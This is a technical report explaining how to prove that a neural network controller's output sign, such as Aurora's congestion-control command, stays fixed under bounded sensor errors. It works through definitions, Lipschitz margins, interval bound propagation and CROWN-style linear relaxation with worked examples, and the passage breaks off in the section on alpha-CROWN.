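# Local robustness of neural network controllers: does the output keep its sign under small sensor noise?

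## What does a neural network controller do, and what does the sign of its output decide?

A controller is a function that maps sensor readings to a command. Thermostats contain one, as do the autopilots that hold aircraft level. Engineers traditionally write these functions by hand, as rules or formulas. A neural network controller instead uses a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants come from training on data or in simulation. In many such controllers the output is a single number, and its sign sets a direction, such as left or right, or faster or slower. Sensor readings are never exact. Local robustness certification is the attempt to prove, for one given set of readings, that no error up to a stated size in each reading can reverse the sign, or else to find an error that does.

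### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the system on the receiving end of the command the plant, even when it is a network link or a cluster of computers. Sensors measure the plant, the controller computes a command from the measurements, the command changes the plant, and a moment later the sensors measure the changed plant. Controller and plant running together in this way form a closed loop. In a review of neural network control at the European particle physics laboratory, Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, write one turn of the loop as three equations:

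- measurement: y_t = h(x_t, t)
- command: u_t = κ(r_t, y_t, t)
- next state of the plant: x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, t)

Here x_t is the state of the plant at time step t, y_t the measurement, r_t the target value and u_t the command. The function κ is the controller, which a neural network replaces. CERN has projects that do this to regulate cooling towers and steer particle beams. Sensor error enters through h, so it is already mixed into y_t when it reaches the network, which has no other access to the true state. Checking κ alone cannot show whether one wrong command then dies out or grows into an oscillation, because that depends on all three functions.

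### One pass through a ReLU network

Most controllers that researchers have verified are feedforward networks, in which numbers pass from layer to layer and never loop back. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is usually a weighted sum without ReLU.

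Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, give a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. For the readings (1, 1) the calculation runs as follows:

- The first hidden layer gives ReLU(1 + 2 + 1) = 4 and ReLU(−5 + 1 + 2) = ReLU(−2) = 0.
- In the second hidden layer the neuron at 0 contributes nothing, which leaves ReLU(−2·4 + 1) = 0 and ReLU(3·4 − 3) = 9.
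- The output is −2·9 = −18.

If the sign represents direction, this output is a fairly strong command in the negative direction. Near (1, 1), the same two neurons stay at zero, so the network computes −6x₁ − 12x₂. An error of 0.1 in each reading can therefore change the output by at most 1.8, which leaves it negative. Further away, other neurons switch on or off and a different linear formula applies. A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ such on-off patterns, so this one-line calculation becomes hard for a network of realistic size.

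### Direction and strength

Gymnasium, a software library of simulated control tasks, has two versions of a balancing problem in which the controller pushes a cart along a track to keep the pole hinged on top of it upright. In *Inverted Pendulum*, the command is a number between −3 and 3. Its sign gives the direction of the push and its size gives the force. In *Cart Pole*, the command is only 0 or 1, and the cart gets a fixed push to the left or to the right.

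A reversed sign has very different effects in these two designs. If the output is a signed force, a change from 0.02 to −0.02 alters the push by 0.04 newtons, which barely affects the cart. If the designer uses only the sign, the same change reverses the full push. Thermostats and other on-off controllers also work this way, and they tend to make the controlled quantity oscillate around its target.

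Other controllers pick from a list, so their output has no sign. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) describes Pensieve, a learned controller for video streaming that selects one of six bitrates between 300 Kbps and 4.3 Mbps for the next piece of video. Its network computes a score for each bitrate, and Pensieve selects the bitrate with the highest score. Subtracting another bitrate's score from the highest one gives a real number, and the choice changes when that number turns negative. With six bitrates there are five such differences to check, so much of what holds for one signed output also holds for controllers that pick from a list.

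### Aurora

Congestion control sets how fast a computer sends data over a shared link. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, and sending too fast fills queues until packets are lost. TCP CUBIC, the default method in Linux, follows handwritten rules. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network called Aurora for this task in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out commands, receives a numerical reward and adjusts the network to increase that reward. Aurora's reward rose with throughput and fell with delay and packet loss. Researchers still use Aurora as a point of comparison. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that on a link of varying capacity, Aurora reached 93% utilization, nearly 30 percentage points above CUBIC.

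Aurora divides time into short intervals and keeps the sending rate constant within each. From the acknowledgments that the receiver sends back, it computes three numbers per interval:

- the latency gradient, which is how fast packet delay is rising or falling;
- the latency ratio, which is the mean delay in the interval divided by the smallest mean delay of any interval in the connection so far;
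- the sending ratio, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged.

On an uncrowded link without losses, these measures are near 0, 1 and 1. Jay and colleagues preferred relative measures to raw milliseconds because they wanted one network to work on links of very different speeds. The network's input is a history of the last k intervals, so that it captures trends. They tried histories of 1 to 10 intervals and found that 2 eventually did about as well as 10, while 1 was too few to learn a comparable policy in the training time they allowed. A history of 10 intervals gives the network 30 input numbers.

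The network's single output, a, then changes the sending rate:

- if a ≥ 0, new rate = old rate × (1 + αa)
- if a < 0, new rate = old rate ÷ (1 − αa)

Jay and colleagues set α to 0.025 and describe it as a scaling factor to dampen oscillations. An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%, and a following output of −1 restores the original rate. Because negative outputs divide the rate, no output can reduce it to zero or below. Multiplying by (1 + αa) instead would bring it to zero at a = −40.

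Both branches leave the rate unchanged at a = 0, so the command does not jump when the output crosses zero. For a sender at 20 Mbps, a flip from 0.1 to −0.1 makes the next rate 19.95 Mbps instead of 20.05, while a flip from 4 to −4 makes it about 18.2 Mbps instead of 22. A single flip near zero therefore has little effect, but repeated flips compound. About 28 outputs of 1 in a row double the rate, and 28 outputs of −1 halve it, so a sender that outputs −1 instead of 1 for that long ends up at about a quarter of the rate it should have had.

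The versions of Aurora that researchers verify differ slightly from the original. Jay and colleagues used hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function that many verification tools cannot handle. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, retrained the network with 30 inputs and obtained similar rewards. Zangooei and colleagues use a ReLU version with 9 inputs, which replaces the sending ratio with its inverse, the fraction of packets acknowledged. They also treat the network's output as the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, from which the sender draws its command. The sign of the output then makes one direction more likely but does not guarantee it. With a mean of 0.25, about 31% of the draws are still negative. Deployed controllers commonly skip the draw and use the most probable command, which for a normal distribution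 is the mean, so the sign of the output again decides the direction.

### Where reading errors come from

Aurora's evaluation includes an example of sensor noise. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on simulated links with delays between 50 and 500 milliseconds, then tested it in an emulated network that handled real packets. Packet processing added about 1 millisecond of noise, which the training had not included, and Aurora performed poorly on links with a 1-millisecond delay. This is unsurprising, because one extra millisecond raises the latency ratio from 1 to 2 on such a link, but only to 1.02 on a 50-millisecond link.

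Noise is one of several causes of error. Zangooei and colleagues mention the varying timing of measurements and their limited precision, which amounts to a rounding error. Delay has a similar effect, because Aurora's readings describe the link as it was when the acknowledged packets were sent, and conditions may have changed since. Someone may also tamper with the readings, for instance by holding back packets along the route so that the delay appears to rise. Fink and colleagues also list environmental disturbances and inaccurate models.

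A worst-case check does not distinguish between errors caused by jitter, rounding or an attacker. It takes one number, δ, and covers every set of readings in which each entry is within δ of the reported value. If a latency ratio is off by 0.008, the network receives the same number whatever the cause. The engineer does not have to estimate how likely each error is, which would be nearly meaningless for an attacker.

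However, some kinds of noise have no firm upper limit and will occasionally exceed any δ. The check also allows any combination of errors across the entries, whereas real errors can be related. In Aurora, for example, the latency gradient and the latency ratio come from the same packet delays, and one bad interval stays in the history until newer ones push it out. A check may therefore report a flip that no physical noise would produce. A proof that no flip exists still holds as long as the real errors stay within δ, because it covers every such combination.

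### Why random tests can miss a flip

Instead of proving that the sign stays the same, one can repeatedly add random errors to the readings and check whether it changes. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that testing can reveal flaws but cannot show that there are none, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) gives the same reason for using formal methods. For sign flips, this limitation can be quantified.

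Suppose that, near some input, a controller's output is the sum of its 30 readings plus a constant. The output is currently 20δ, and each reading may be off by up to δ. If all 30 readings are too low by δ, the output falls to −10δ and changes sign. Random testing is very unlikely to find this case because random errors mostly cancel out. If each error is independent and uniformly distributed between −δ and δ, their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2δ, and the chance that it reaches −20δ is below one in ten billion. A billion random trials would almost certainly miss the sign change. We can prove without any trials that an output above 30δ keeps its sign, because the errors cannot lower the sum by more than 30δ.

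Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, calculated this gap for any linear function whose sign decides between two classes. They compared the smallest error that can flip the sign with the amount of random noise that flips it with some fixed, small probability. If an error's size is measured by its largest entry, the ratio between the two is, up to constant factors, the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 when only one reading has any weight, in which case random testing does well, and rises to √d when all d readings have equal weight. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already proved a gap of order √d for errors measured by Euclidean length.

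For weights in a random direction, the ratio approaches roughly 0.8√d as the number of readings, d, grows. That is over 300 for an image with 150,000 pixel values but only about 4.4 for Aurora's 30 inputs, so the gap is much smaller for controllers than for the image classifiers on which Franceschi and colleagues tested their theory. The smaller gap still matters. A tester could compensate by making the noise four or five times larger, but any flip found might then lie outside the errors the sensors can make.

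Trained networks are also nonlinear, and they can behave badly in small regions of the input space that samples rarely reach. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports such a case for Particle World, a simple simulated task in which an agent must reach a target without hitting obstacles. The five best trained models seemed safe in ordinary evaluation, but formal verification found inputs for each model that could lead to a collision. These counterexamples do not show how often an agent would meet such inputs in operation.

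## What does it mean for the sign to be locally robust?

A network is locally robust at an input if its decision stays the same when that input changes slightly. The usual definition is for classifiers, which assign each input one of several labels. It also applies to a controller with a single output if we treat the output's two signs as two labels.

### The definition for labels

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, write N(x) for the label that a network N assigns to an input x. The network is δ-locally robust at an input x₀ if the following holds for every x:

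- if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, then N(x) = N(x₀).

Here ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The definition doesn't specify a norm, but the same researchers had already chosen the infinity norm in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced their verification program of that name. The infinity norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its entries, so x is within δ of x₀ if no entry differs by more than δ.

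The network computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Katz and colleagues require the highest score to be strictly greater than all the others, so an input with a tie for first place has no label.

The definition compares the label at x with the network's own label at x₀, which may be wrong. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) uses the term classification robustness for a stricter version, which requires the correct label throughout the neighbourhood. This requirement can be applied to images that people have labelled. Zangooei and colleagues point out that for learned controllers, nobody knows the best command in advance, so the network's own output has to serve as the reference.

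A certificate of local robustness shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a classifier is confidently wrong at x₀, it stays wrong at every input the certificate covers. Similarly, if Aurora speeds up on an already congested link, a certificate at that input guarantees only that it will still speed up under small sensor errors.

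### The sign as a label

Let f be a controller with one output. Give it two labels, "positive" with score f(x) and "negative" with score −f(x). The first score is higher exactly when f(x) is above zero, and the second exactly when f(x) is below zero. Two inputs then have the same label if their outputs are both positive or both negative, which is the same as saying that the product of the outputs is positive. With the infinity norm, the definition becomes:

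- for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, f(x)·f(x₀) > 0.

The perturbation box around x₀ is the set of inputs x that satisfy the distance condition. A sign flip is an x in the box that violates the inequality.

Conversely, the decision of a two-class classifier can be expressed as a sign. Brau and colleagues merge the classifier's two scores into one, F = F₁ − F₂, which is zero on the boundary between the classes. The threshold can also be a number other than zero. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a small glider that steers by shifting its centre of mass. Outputs above 0.187 make it pitch down and outputs below 0.187 make it pitch up, so the sign of the output minus 0.187 gives the direction of pitch.

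A toy controller with two readings and two hidden neurons makes the definition concrete:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5

At x₀ = (1, 0.5) the hidden neurons give 1.5 and 0.5, and the output is 1.5 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. For δ = 0.1, the perturbation box is the square in which x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The sign is 0.1-locally robust at x₀ if f is positive at every point of this square, including the infinitely many points that are never tested.

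### What happens at zero

An output of exactly zero gives both labels the same score, so the input has no label and counts as a sign flip. The product rule gives the same result, since zero is not greater than zero. This convention suits Aurora, where a zero output leaves the sending rate unchanged. If the output at x₀ is zero, the sign is not robust there for any δ, including δ = 0. Brau and colleagues state that every classifier is robust at every point when the permitted error is zero, but their classifiers always return a class.

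The convention affects how to search for a counterexample. If f(x₀) is positive, the search must look for an x in the box with f(x) ≤ 0. Katz and colleagues use Reluplex to look for an input with a different label, which, taken literally, excludes ties. The two searches give different results only when the output reaches zero inside the box without going below it. This can happen with ReLU networks. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) with x₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2 is zero on a quarter of the box and never negative.

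Some checks are deliberately more lenient. Zangooei and colleagues count a reversal in Aurora only if the output goes from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25, or the other way round, so a change from 0.1 to −0.1 passes their check but fails the strict one. Their sender draws its command at random around the output, so an output close to zero does little to determine the command's direction.

### Why the infinity norm suits sensors

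Manufacturers often state a sensor's accuracy as a tolerance, such as ±0.5 °C. With several sensors, each reading has its own interval, and all combinations of values from these intervals form a box. The infinity norm describes exactly this shape, so a large error in one reading does not reduce the error allowed in another.

A single δ makes sense only if the readings share a scale. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that a robot's input may combine positions, angles and joint torques, which differ in scale and measurement error. They divide each entry's deviation by its own error bound εᵢ, so the condition becomes |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| / εᵢ ≤ 1 for every i. Suppose a thermometer is accurate to 0.5 °C and a pressure gauge to 200 pascals. A temperature of 20 °C becomes 40 and a pressure of 100,000 pascals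 becomes 500, and each rescaled reading can be off by at most 1. Setting δ = 1 then covers the stated tolerances, and δ = 2 covers errors twice as large in both sensors. To keep the controller's output the same, the engineer multiplies the first layer's weights for each reading by εᵢ. If an entry has no error, such as a stored target value, εᵢ is zero and the check holds that entry fixed.

Many engineers instead scale each input by its range in the training data. In the glider of Kessler and colleagues, the pitch angle runs from −0.93 to −0.07 and one of the position coordinates from 0.48 to 41.7. Without scaling, an error of 0.01 is about 1.2% of the angle's range but only 0.02% of the position's. Kessler and colleagues rescaled all inputs to lie between 0 and 1. One of their verification tools did not support this, so they built the rescaling into extra layers of the network. Scaling by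 range makes δ the same fraction of every input's range, but it ignores how accurate the sensors are. After rescaling, δ = 0.01 allows an error of 0.41 in the position. If the position sensor is accurate to 0.05, the box is about eight times too wide in that direction, and a check may report a sign flip that the sensor's error could never cause.

The box can be centred on either the true readings or the measured ones, because if the measured readings are within δ of the true ones, the true ones are also within δ of the measured ones. The controller receives only the measured readings, so Everett and colleagues centre the box on those. If the sign is fixed throughout that box, the command has the same sign as it would have had with perfect sensors.

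### What changes under the Euclidean norm

The Euclidean norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared errors. Under this norm, the allowed errors form a ball of radius δ instead of a box, so one reading can be off by the full δ only if all the others are exact. If all 30 of Aurora's readings are off by the same amount, that amount can be at most δ/√30, or about 0.18δ. A Euclidean certificate would need a radius of about 5.5δ to cover the whole box.

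Both robustness radii have exact formulas for linear functions, and *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) gives short proofs of them. The margin is the output's distance from zero. Under the infinity norm, the radius is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Under the Euclidean norm, it is the margin divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the earlier controller that adds up 30 readings, an output of 20 gives a radius of 20/30, or about 0.67, under the infinity norm and 20/√30, or about 3.65, under the Euclidean norm. If each sensor can be off by 1, a Euclidean certificate for radius 1 is correct but of little use, because errors of 0.7 in the same direction on all 30 sensors would flip the sign.

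The norm also affects how hard the check is. A box is a set of linear inequalities, two per reading, and a ReLU network is linear once each neuron is fixed as on or off. For a given on-off pattern, searching for a sign flip therefore only requires solving linear inequalities, which computers do efficiently. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) uses this to prove that whenever a ReLU network is not robust, there is short evidence, essentially the on-off pattern, that a computer can check quickly. The proof covers the infinity norm and the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute errors, but fails for the Euclidean norm because its constraint is quadratic. Finding the right pattern can still take very long under any of these norms.

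### Limits on the change in output

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) notes that robustness has no agreed definition and proposes a template with three parts: which inputs are possible, how far an input may be from x₀, and what change in behaviour counts as a failure. For sign robustness, the box sets the distance limit and a sign flip is the failure. The box may contain impossible readings, which the first part of the template can exclude. For example, Aurora's latency ratio is by definition never below 1, but a box of half-width 0.01 around a ratio of 1.005 includes 0.998.

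Other choices of what counts as a failure give related properties. Three of them matter for a controller with one output. Each has to hold for every x in the box:

- **Bounded change:** |f(x) − f(x₀)| < ε.
- **Lipschitz bound:** |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ L·‖x − x₀‖∞.
- **Fixed sign:** f(x)·f(x₀) > 0.

Katz and colleagues call bounded change in the output (δ, ε)-local robustness and apply it to every score of a classifier. The constant L in the Lipschitz bound limits how much the output can change per unit of input error.

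Casadio and colleagues show that the Lipschitz bound is a stronger condition than bounded change. If the Lipschitz bound holds, the output cannot change by more than Lδ anywhere in the box, but bounded change does not imply the Lipschitz bound. For example, if the output rises by 0.1 within a distance of 0.001 from x₀ and is flat beyond that, the total change never exceeds 0.1 however large the box is, but L has to be at least 100.

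A fixed sign and a limit on the change are different requirements, and neither implies the other. Two controllers with a single reading illustrate this:

- f(x) = 0.01 + 100·ReLU(x), at x₀ = 0 with δ = 0.1, has outputs from 0.01 to 10.01. The output can grow a thousandfold, but it is always positive.
- f(x) = x, at x₀ = 0.01 with δ = 0.02, has outputs from −0.01 to 0.03. The output never changes by more than 0.02, but the sign flips.

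Casadio and colleagues give a similar example for a network that recognises handwritten digits. If its confidence that an image shows a 7 rises from 51% to 91%, the label stays the same, but a drop from 51% to 49% changes it. They also compared the properties on 200 test images of clothing, with errors of up to 0.1 per pixel. For a network trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, their verifier proved for all of the images that the scores changed by at most 10, but for only 34% that the correct label was preserved. A Lipschitz bound with L = 10 held for none of the images.

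Katz and colleagues prefer bounded change to a fixed label because bounded change remains a sensible requirement near the boundary between two labels, where even a good classifier has to switch. Casadio and colleagues advise against fixed-label properties where possible. For a controller, the better choice depends on what the plant receives. If the plant receives a signed force, a sudden jump in strength does more harm than a flip near zero, so bounded change is the more relevant property. If it receives only the sign, a jump that keeps the sign has no effect, so a fixed sign is the property to check. This makes the advice from Casadio and colleagues much less convincing for on-off controllers. Aurora uses both the sign and the size of its output, so there is a case for checking both properties.

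### From a margin to a guarantee

Although the properties differ, a limit on the change can prove that the sign is fixed, provided that the output starts far enough from zero. Let m = |f(x₀)| be the margin, and suppose that m is positive and that the Lipschitz bound holds with constant L. Then the sign is robust for every δ below m/L:

1. For every x in the box, the output differs from f(x₀) by at most Lδ, which is less than m.
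2. If f(x₀) = m, then f(x) > m − m = 0.
3. If f(x₀) = −m, then f(x) < −m + m = 0.

In both cases f(x) has the same sign as f(x₀). The inequality δ < m/L must be strict. For f(x) = x at x₀ = 1, m and L are both 1, and a box with δ = 1 contains the input 0, where the output is zero. The general theorem for classifiers in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also requires a strict inequality.

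For errors measured in the infinity norm, L is the largest sum, anywhere in the box, of the absolute slopes of f with respect to each reading. In the toy controller this sum is never more than 2, so the output is guaranteed to stay positive for every δ below 0.75/2 = 0.375.

Results for classifiers often contain an extra factor of two. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) builds networks in which no score can change by more than the largest input error. It certifies a radius of only half the gap between the two highest scores, because the higher score may fall while the lower one rises. A controller with a single output has no second score, so it avoids this factor. If the output is the difference between two scores, the factor returns unless the engineer bounds that difference directly.

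If we know only the margin m and the constant L, m/L is the best possible guarantee, since a linear function with the same margin and constant reaches zero at exactly that distance. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves the corresponding statement for classifiers. But m/L can greatly understate the robustness of a particular controller. The function 0.01 + 100·ReLU(x) has a margin of 0.01 at x₀ = 0 and a constant of 100, so m/L guarantees the sign only for errors below 0.0001, even though no error can flip it.

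The result also depends on a valid value for L. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers always gives a valid value, but Brau and colleagues warn that it is typically much too large. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) instead estimates the largest slope near x₀ from a sample of points, using extreme value theory. This usually gives a more realistic radius but doesn't prove that the sign stays the same within it. If the sample misses a steep region, the estimate of L is too low and m/L overstates the error that the controller can tolerate.

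### Two reservations about the definition

Katz and colleagues caution that their definition covers only the inputs that somebody checks. A proof at x₀ covers every input in the box around x₀, but guarantees nothing outside it. They suggest drawing test inputs from a distribution that resembles real operation, but expect this to help only partly. Zangooei and colleagues add that choosing the inputs takes expert knowledge of the controlled system, and they check whole regions of inputs instead.

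The other reservation is that a suitable δ differs from input to input. A network should tolerate large errors far from any boundary between labels, but close to a boundary it may be acceptable for it to tolerate only tiny ones. The *Reluplex* experiments with a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft show such differences. The program found an error of at most 0.05 that changed the network's advice at two of five arbitrarily chosen inputs, and proved that no error up to 0.1 could change it at the other three.

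An engineer can compute the robustness radius, the largest δ below which the sign stays fixed, instead of choosing δ in advance. A sign that is robust for one δ is also robust for every smaller δ, so a program can find the radius by repeatedly halving an interval. Starting from the range between 0 and 0.1, seven checks locate it to within 0.001. The engineer can compare the radius with the accuracy of the sensors, which does not depend on how close the output is to zero. The sign is not reliable at inputs where the radius is smaller than the sensor error, and any continuous controller that outputs both signs has some such inputs.

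## How can bounds on the output prove that the sign stays fixed?

A perturbation box contains infinitely many inputs, but one lower bound on the output can prove that the sign is the same for all of them. Suppose the output at x₀ is positive and a calculation shows that f(x) ≥ c for every x in the box. If the lower bound c is above zero, the output stays positive throughout the box. The bound can be lower than the smallest output in the box. If the smallest output is 0.7, a bound of 0.1 still proves that the sign stays fixed.

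If the output at x₀ is negative, the proof needs an upper bound below zero. This is the same as proving a lower bound above zero for −f. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, writes every check as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, so F is f when the output at x₀ is positive and −f when it is negative. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also accepts a lower bound of exactly zero, because it counts a zero output as positive. In this report, a zero output counts as a flip, so the lower bound on F must be strictly above zero.

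Finding the exact minimum can take a very long time. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes the choice of method as a trade-off between computing time and conservatism, the gap between the bound and the true minimum. Interval bound propagation is the quickest of the common methods and usually the most conservative.

### Interval bound propagation

This method replaces each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it, and pushes the intervals forward one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the intervals entering a layer by their midpoints μ and half-widths r. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the rules are:

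- **Weighted sum:** the new midpoints are Wμ + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
- **ReLU:** the interval [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

The absolute values are needed because an error can be positive or negative, so a negative weight widens the result as much as a positive one of the same size. The ReLU rule works because ReLU never decreases.

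The toy controller f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 has the output 0.75 at x₀ = (1, 0.5). For δ = 0.3 the calculation is:

1. The inputs have midpoints 1 and 0.5 and half-widths 0.3 and 0.3.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ has midpoint 1.5 and half-width 0.6, so it lies in [0.9, 2.1]. The difference x₁ − x₂ has midpoint 0.5 and the same half-width, so it lies in [−0.1, 1.1].
3. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and turns the second into [0, 1.1].
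4. The output is lowest when the first neuron is at its minimum and the second at its maximum, which gives 0.9 − 0.5·1.1 − 0.5 = −0.15. The opposite choice gives 2.1 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.6.

The output therefore lies in [−0.15, 1.6]. Because the lower bound is negative, this proves nothing about the sign.

The output stays positive, so its sign is fixed. When the second neuron is on, the output equals 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5, which has a minimum of 0.15 at the corner (0.7, 0.2). When it is off, x₂ is at least as large as x₁, so both are at least 0.7 and the output is at least 0.9.

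The interval calculation misses this because it treats the two neurons as independent. The first neuron is 0.9 only when x₁ is 0.7, and the second is 1.1 only when x₁ is 1.3. No input meets both conditions, but the calculation still combines the two values. If we plot the sum against the difference for every input in the box, the points fill a diamond that covers only half of the rectangle formed by the two intervals. The combination that gives −0.15 is a corner of the rectangle, well outside the diamond.

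This error grows with depth because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. Gowal and colleagues note that the bounds are often loose for networks that were not trained with this method in mind. But computing them takes only about as long as two ordinary passes through the network.

The same loss occurs when a controller picks the option with the highest score and we bound each score separately. Suppose one score is h + 0.1 and another is h, where the hidden value h lies between 0 and 1. The first score is always 0.1 higher, but separate bounds only show that the first is at least 0.1 and the second at most 1, which allows a difference as low as −0.9. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the two sets of final weights before computing any bound.

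### Linear relaxation

A better bound has to account for which inputs each neuron depends on. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, a method that does this by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Lines can be added and substituted into each other, so the final bound is a formula in the original sensor readings.

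Let z be the number that enters a ReLU, and suppose we know that z lies between l and u. There are three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and ReLU(z) = z.
- If u ≤ 0, it is always off and ReLU(z) = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is undecided, and αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any α between 0 and 1.

In the last case, the upper line is the chord of the ReLU graph from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. Only undecided neurons introduce error, because the other two cases are exact.

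To get a lower bound on the output, CROWN starts at the last layer and works backwards. If a neuron has a positive coefficient in the formula, lowering its value lowers the output, so CROWN replaces the neuron with the lower line. If the coefficient is negative, CROWN uses the chord. For an upper bound, CROWN reverses these choices.

On the toy controller at δ = 0.3, the steps are:

1. The first neuron's input lies in [0.9, 2.1], so this neuron is always on and contributes exactly x₁ + x₂.
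2. The second neuron's input lies in [−0.1, 1.1], so it is undecided. Its chord has slope 1.1/1.2 = 11/12, which gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1).
3. This neuron has the weight −0.5, so the chord goes into the lower bound: f(x) ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (11/24)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) − 0.5.
4. Collecting terms gives f(x) ≥ (13x₁ + 35x₂ − 13.1)/24.
5. Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest when both readings are as low as possible. At (0.7, 0.2) it is (9.1 + 7 − 13.1)/24 = 0.125.

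The lower bound is positive, which proves that the sign is 0.3-locally robust at x₀. The improvement comes from step 4, where CROWN adds up the two effects of x₁ before choosing a worst case. These effects partly cancel, because a higher x₁ raises the output through the first neuron and lowers it through the second. Interval propagation instead chooses the worst-case x₁ for each neuron separately.

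The last step is to minimise a linear formula a·x + b over the box, which requires no search because the minimum is always a·x₀ + b − δ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …). In the example, the formula equals 0.725 at the centre and the absolute coefficients add up to 2, so the minimum is 0.725 − 0.6 = 0.125. The same rule gives the robustness radius of a linear function, and here it is applied to a linear function that lies below the network's output.

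### Networks with more layers

In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution. It replaces the last hidden layer's ReLUs with lines, writes their inputs in terms of the layer before, and continues until only the readings are left. To draw the lines, CROWN needs l and u for each hidden neuron. For the first hidden layer, interval propagation gives the exact range of each neuron. For later layers, CROWN treats each neuron as if it were the output and runs the same backward calculation.

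*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes how a current program, Luna, computes bounds on a network's output. Luna first runs interval propagation to find the undecided neurons. It then tightens the ranges with backward passes, but skips layers where this cannot help, such as the first layer or one with no undecided neurons. A final backward pass bounds the output.

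Enclosing lines also exist for smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, which the original version of Aurora uses. On positive numbers, this curve flattens as it rises, so a chord lies below it and a tangent line above it. On negative numbers, the chord lies above and the tangent line below. If the interval includes zero, CROWN uses one tangent line above the curve and one below. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, computing the bounds took about 20% longer for functions of this type than for ReLU. This method therefore does not require replacing the hyperbolic tangent with ReLU and retraining, which Eliyahu and colleagues did.

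### What α-CROWN optimises

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, but some give much better bounds than others. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always used the slope of the chord. On two large image classifiers, CROWN's choice raised the average certified radius under the infinity norm by 21% and 26%.

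The line with the smallest area is not always the one that gives the best bound on the output. Take a controller with one reading, h(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) + 0.52, at x₀ = 0.1 with δ = 0.2. The reading lies in [−0.1, 0.3], so the second neuron is always on and the first is undecided. Inserting the lower line gives h(x) ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.02. The result depends on α:

- α = 1, which is CROWN's choice here, gives 0.5·(−0.1) + 0.02 = −0.03.
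- α = 0 gives −0.5·0.3 + 0.02 = −0.13.
- α = 0.5 removes x from the formula and gives 0.02, which proves the sign.

α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues introduced, searches for the best slopes. It gives each undecided neuron its own α. If L(x, α) is the linear lower bound and U(x, α) the linear upper bound, it solves two separate problems:

- lower bound on the output: maximise over α the minimum of L(x, α) over the box;
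- upper bound on the output: minimise over α the maximum of U(x, α) over the box.

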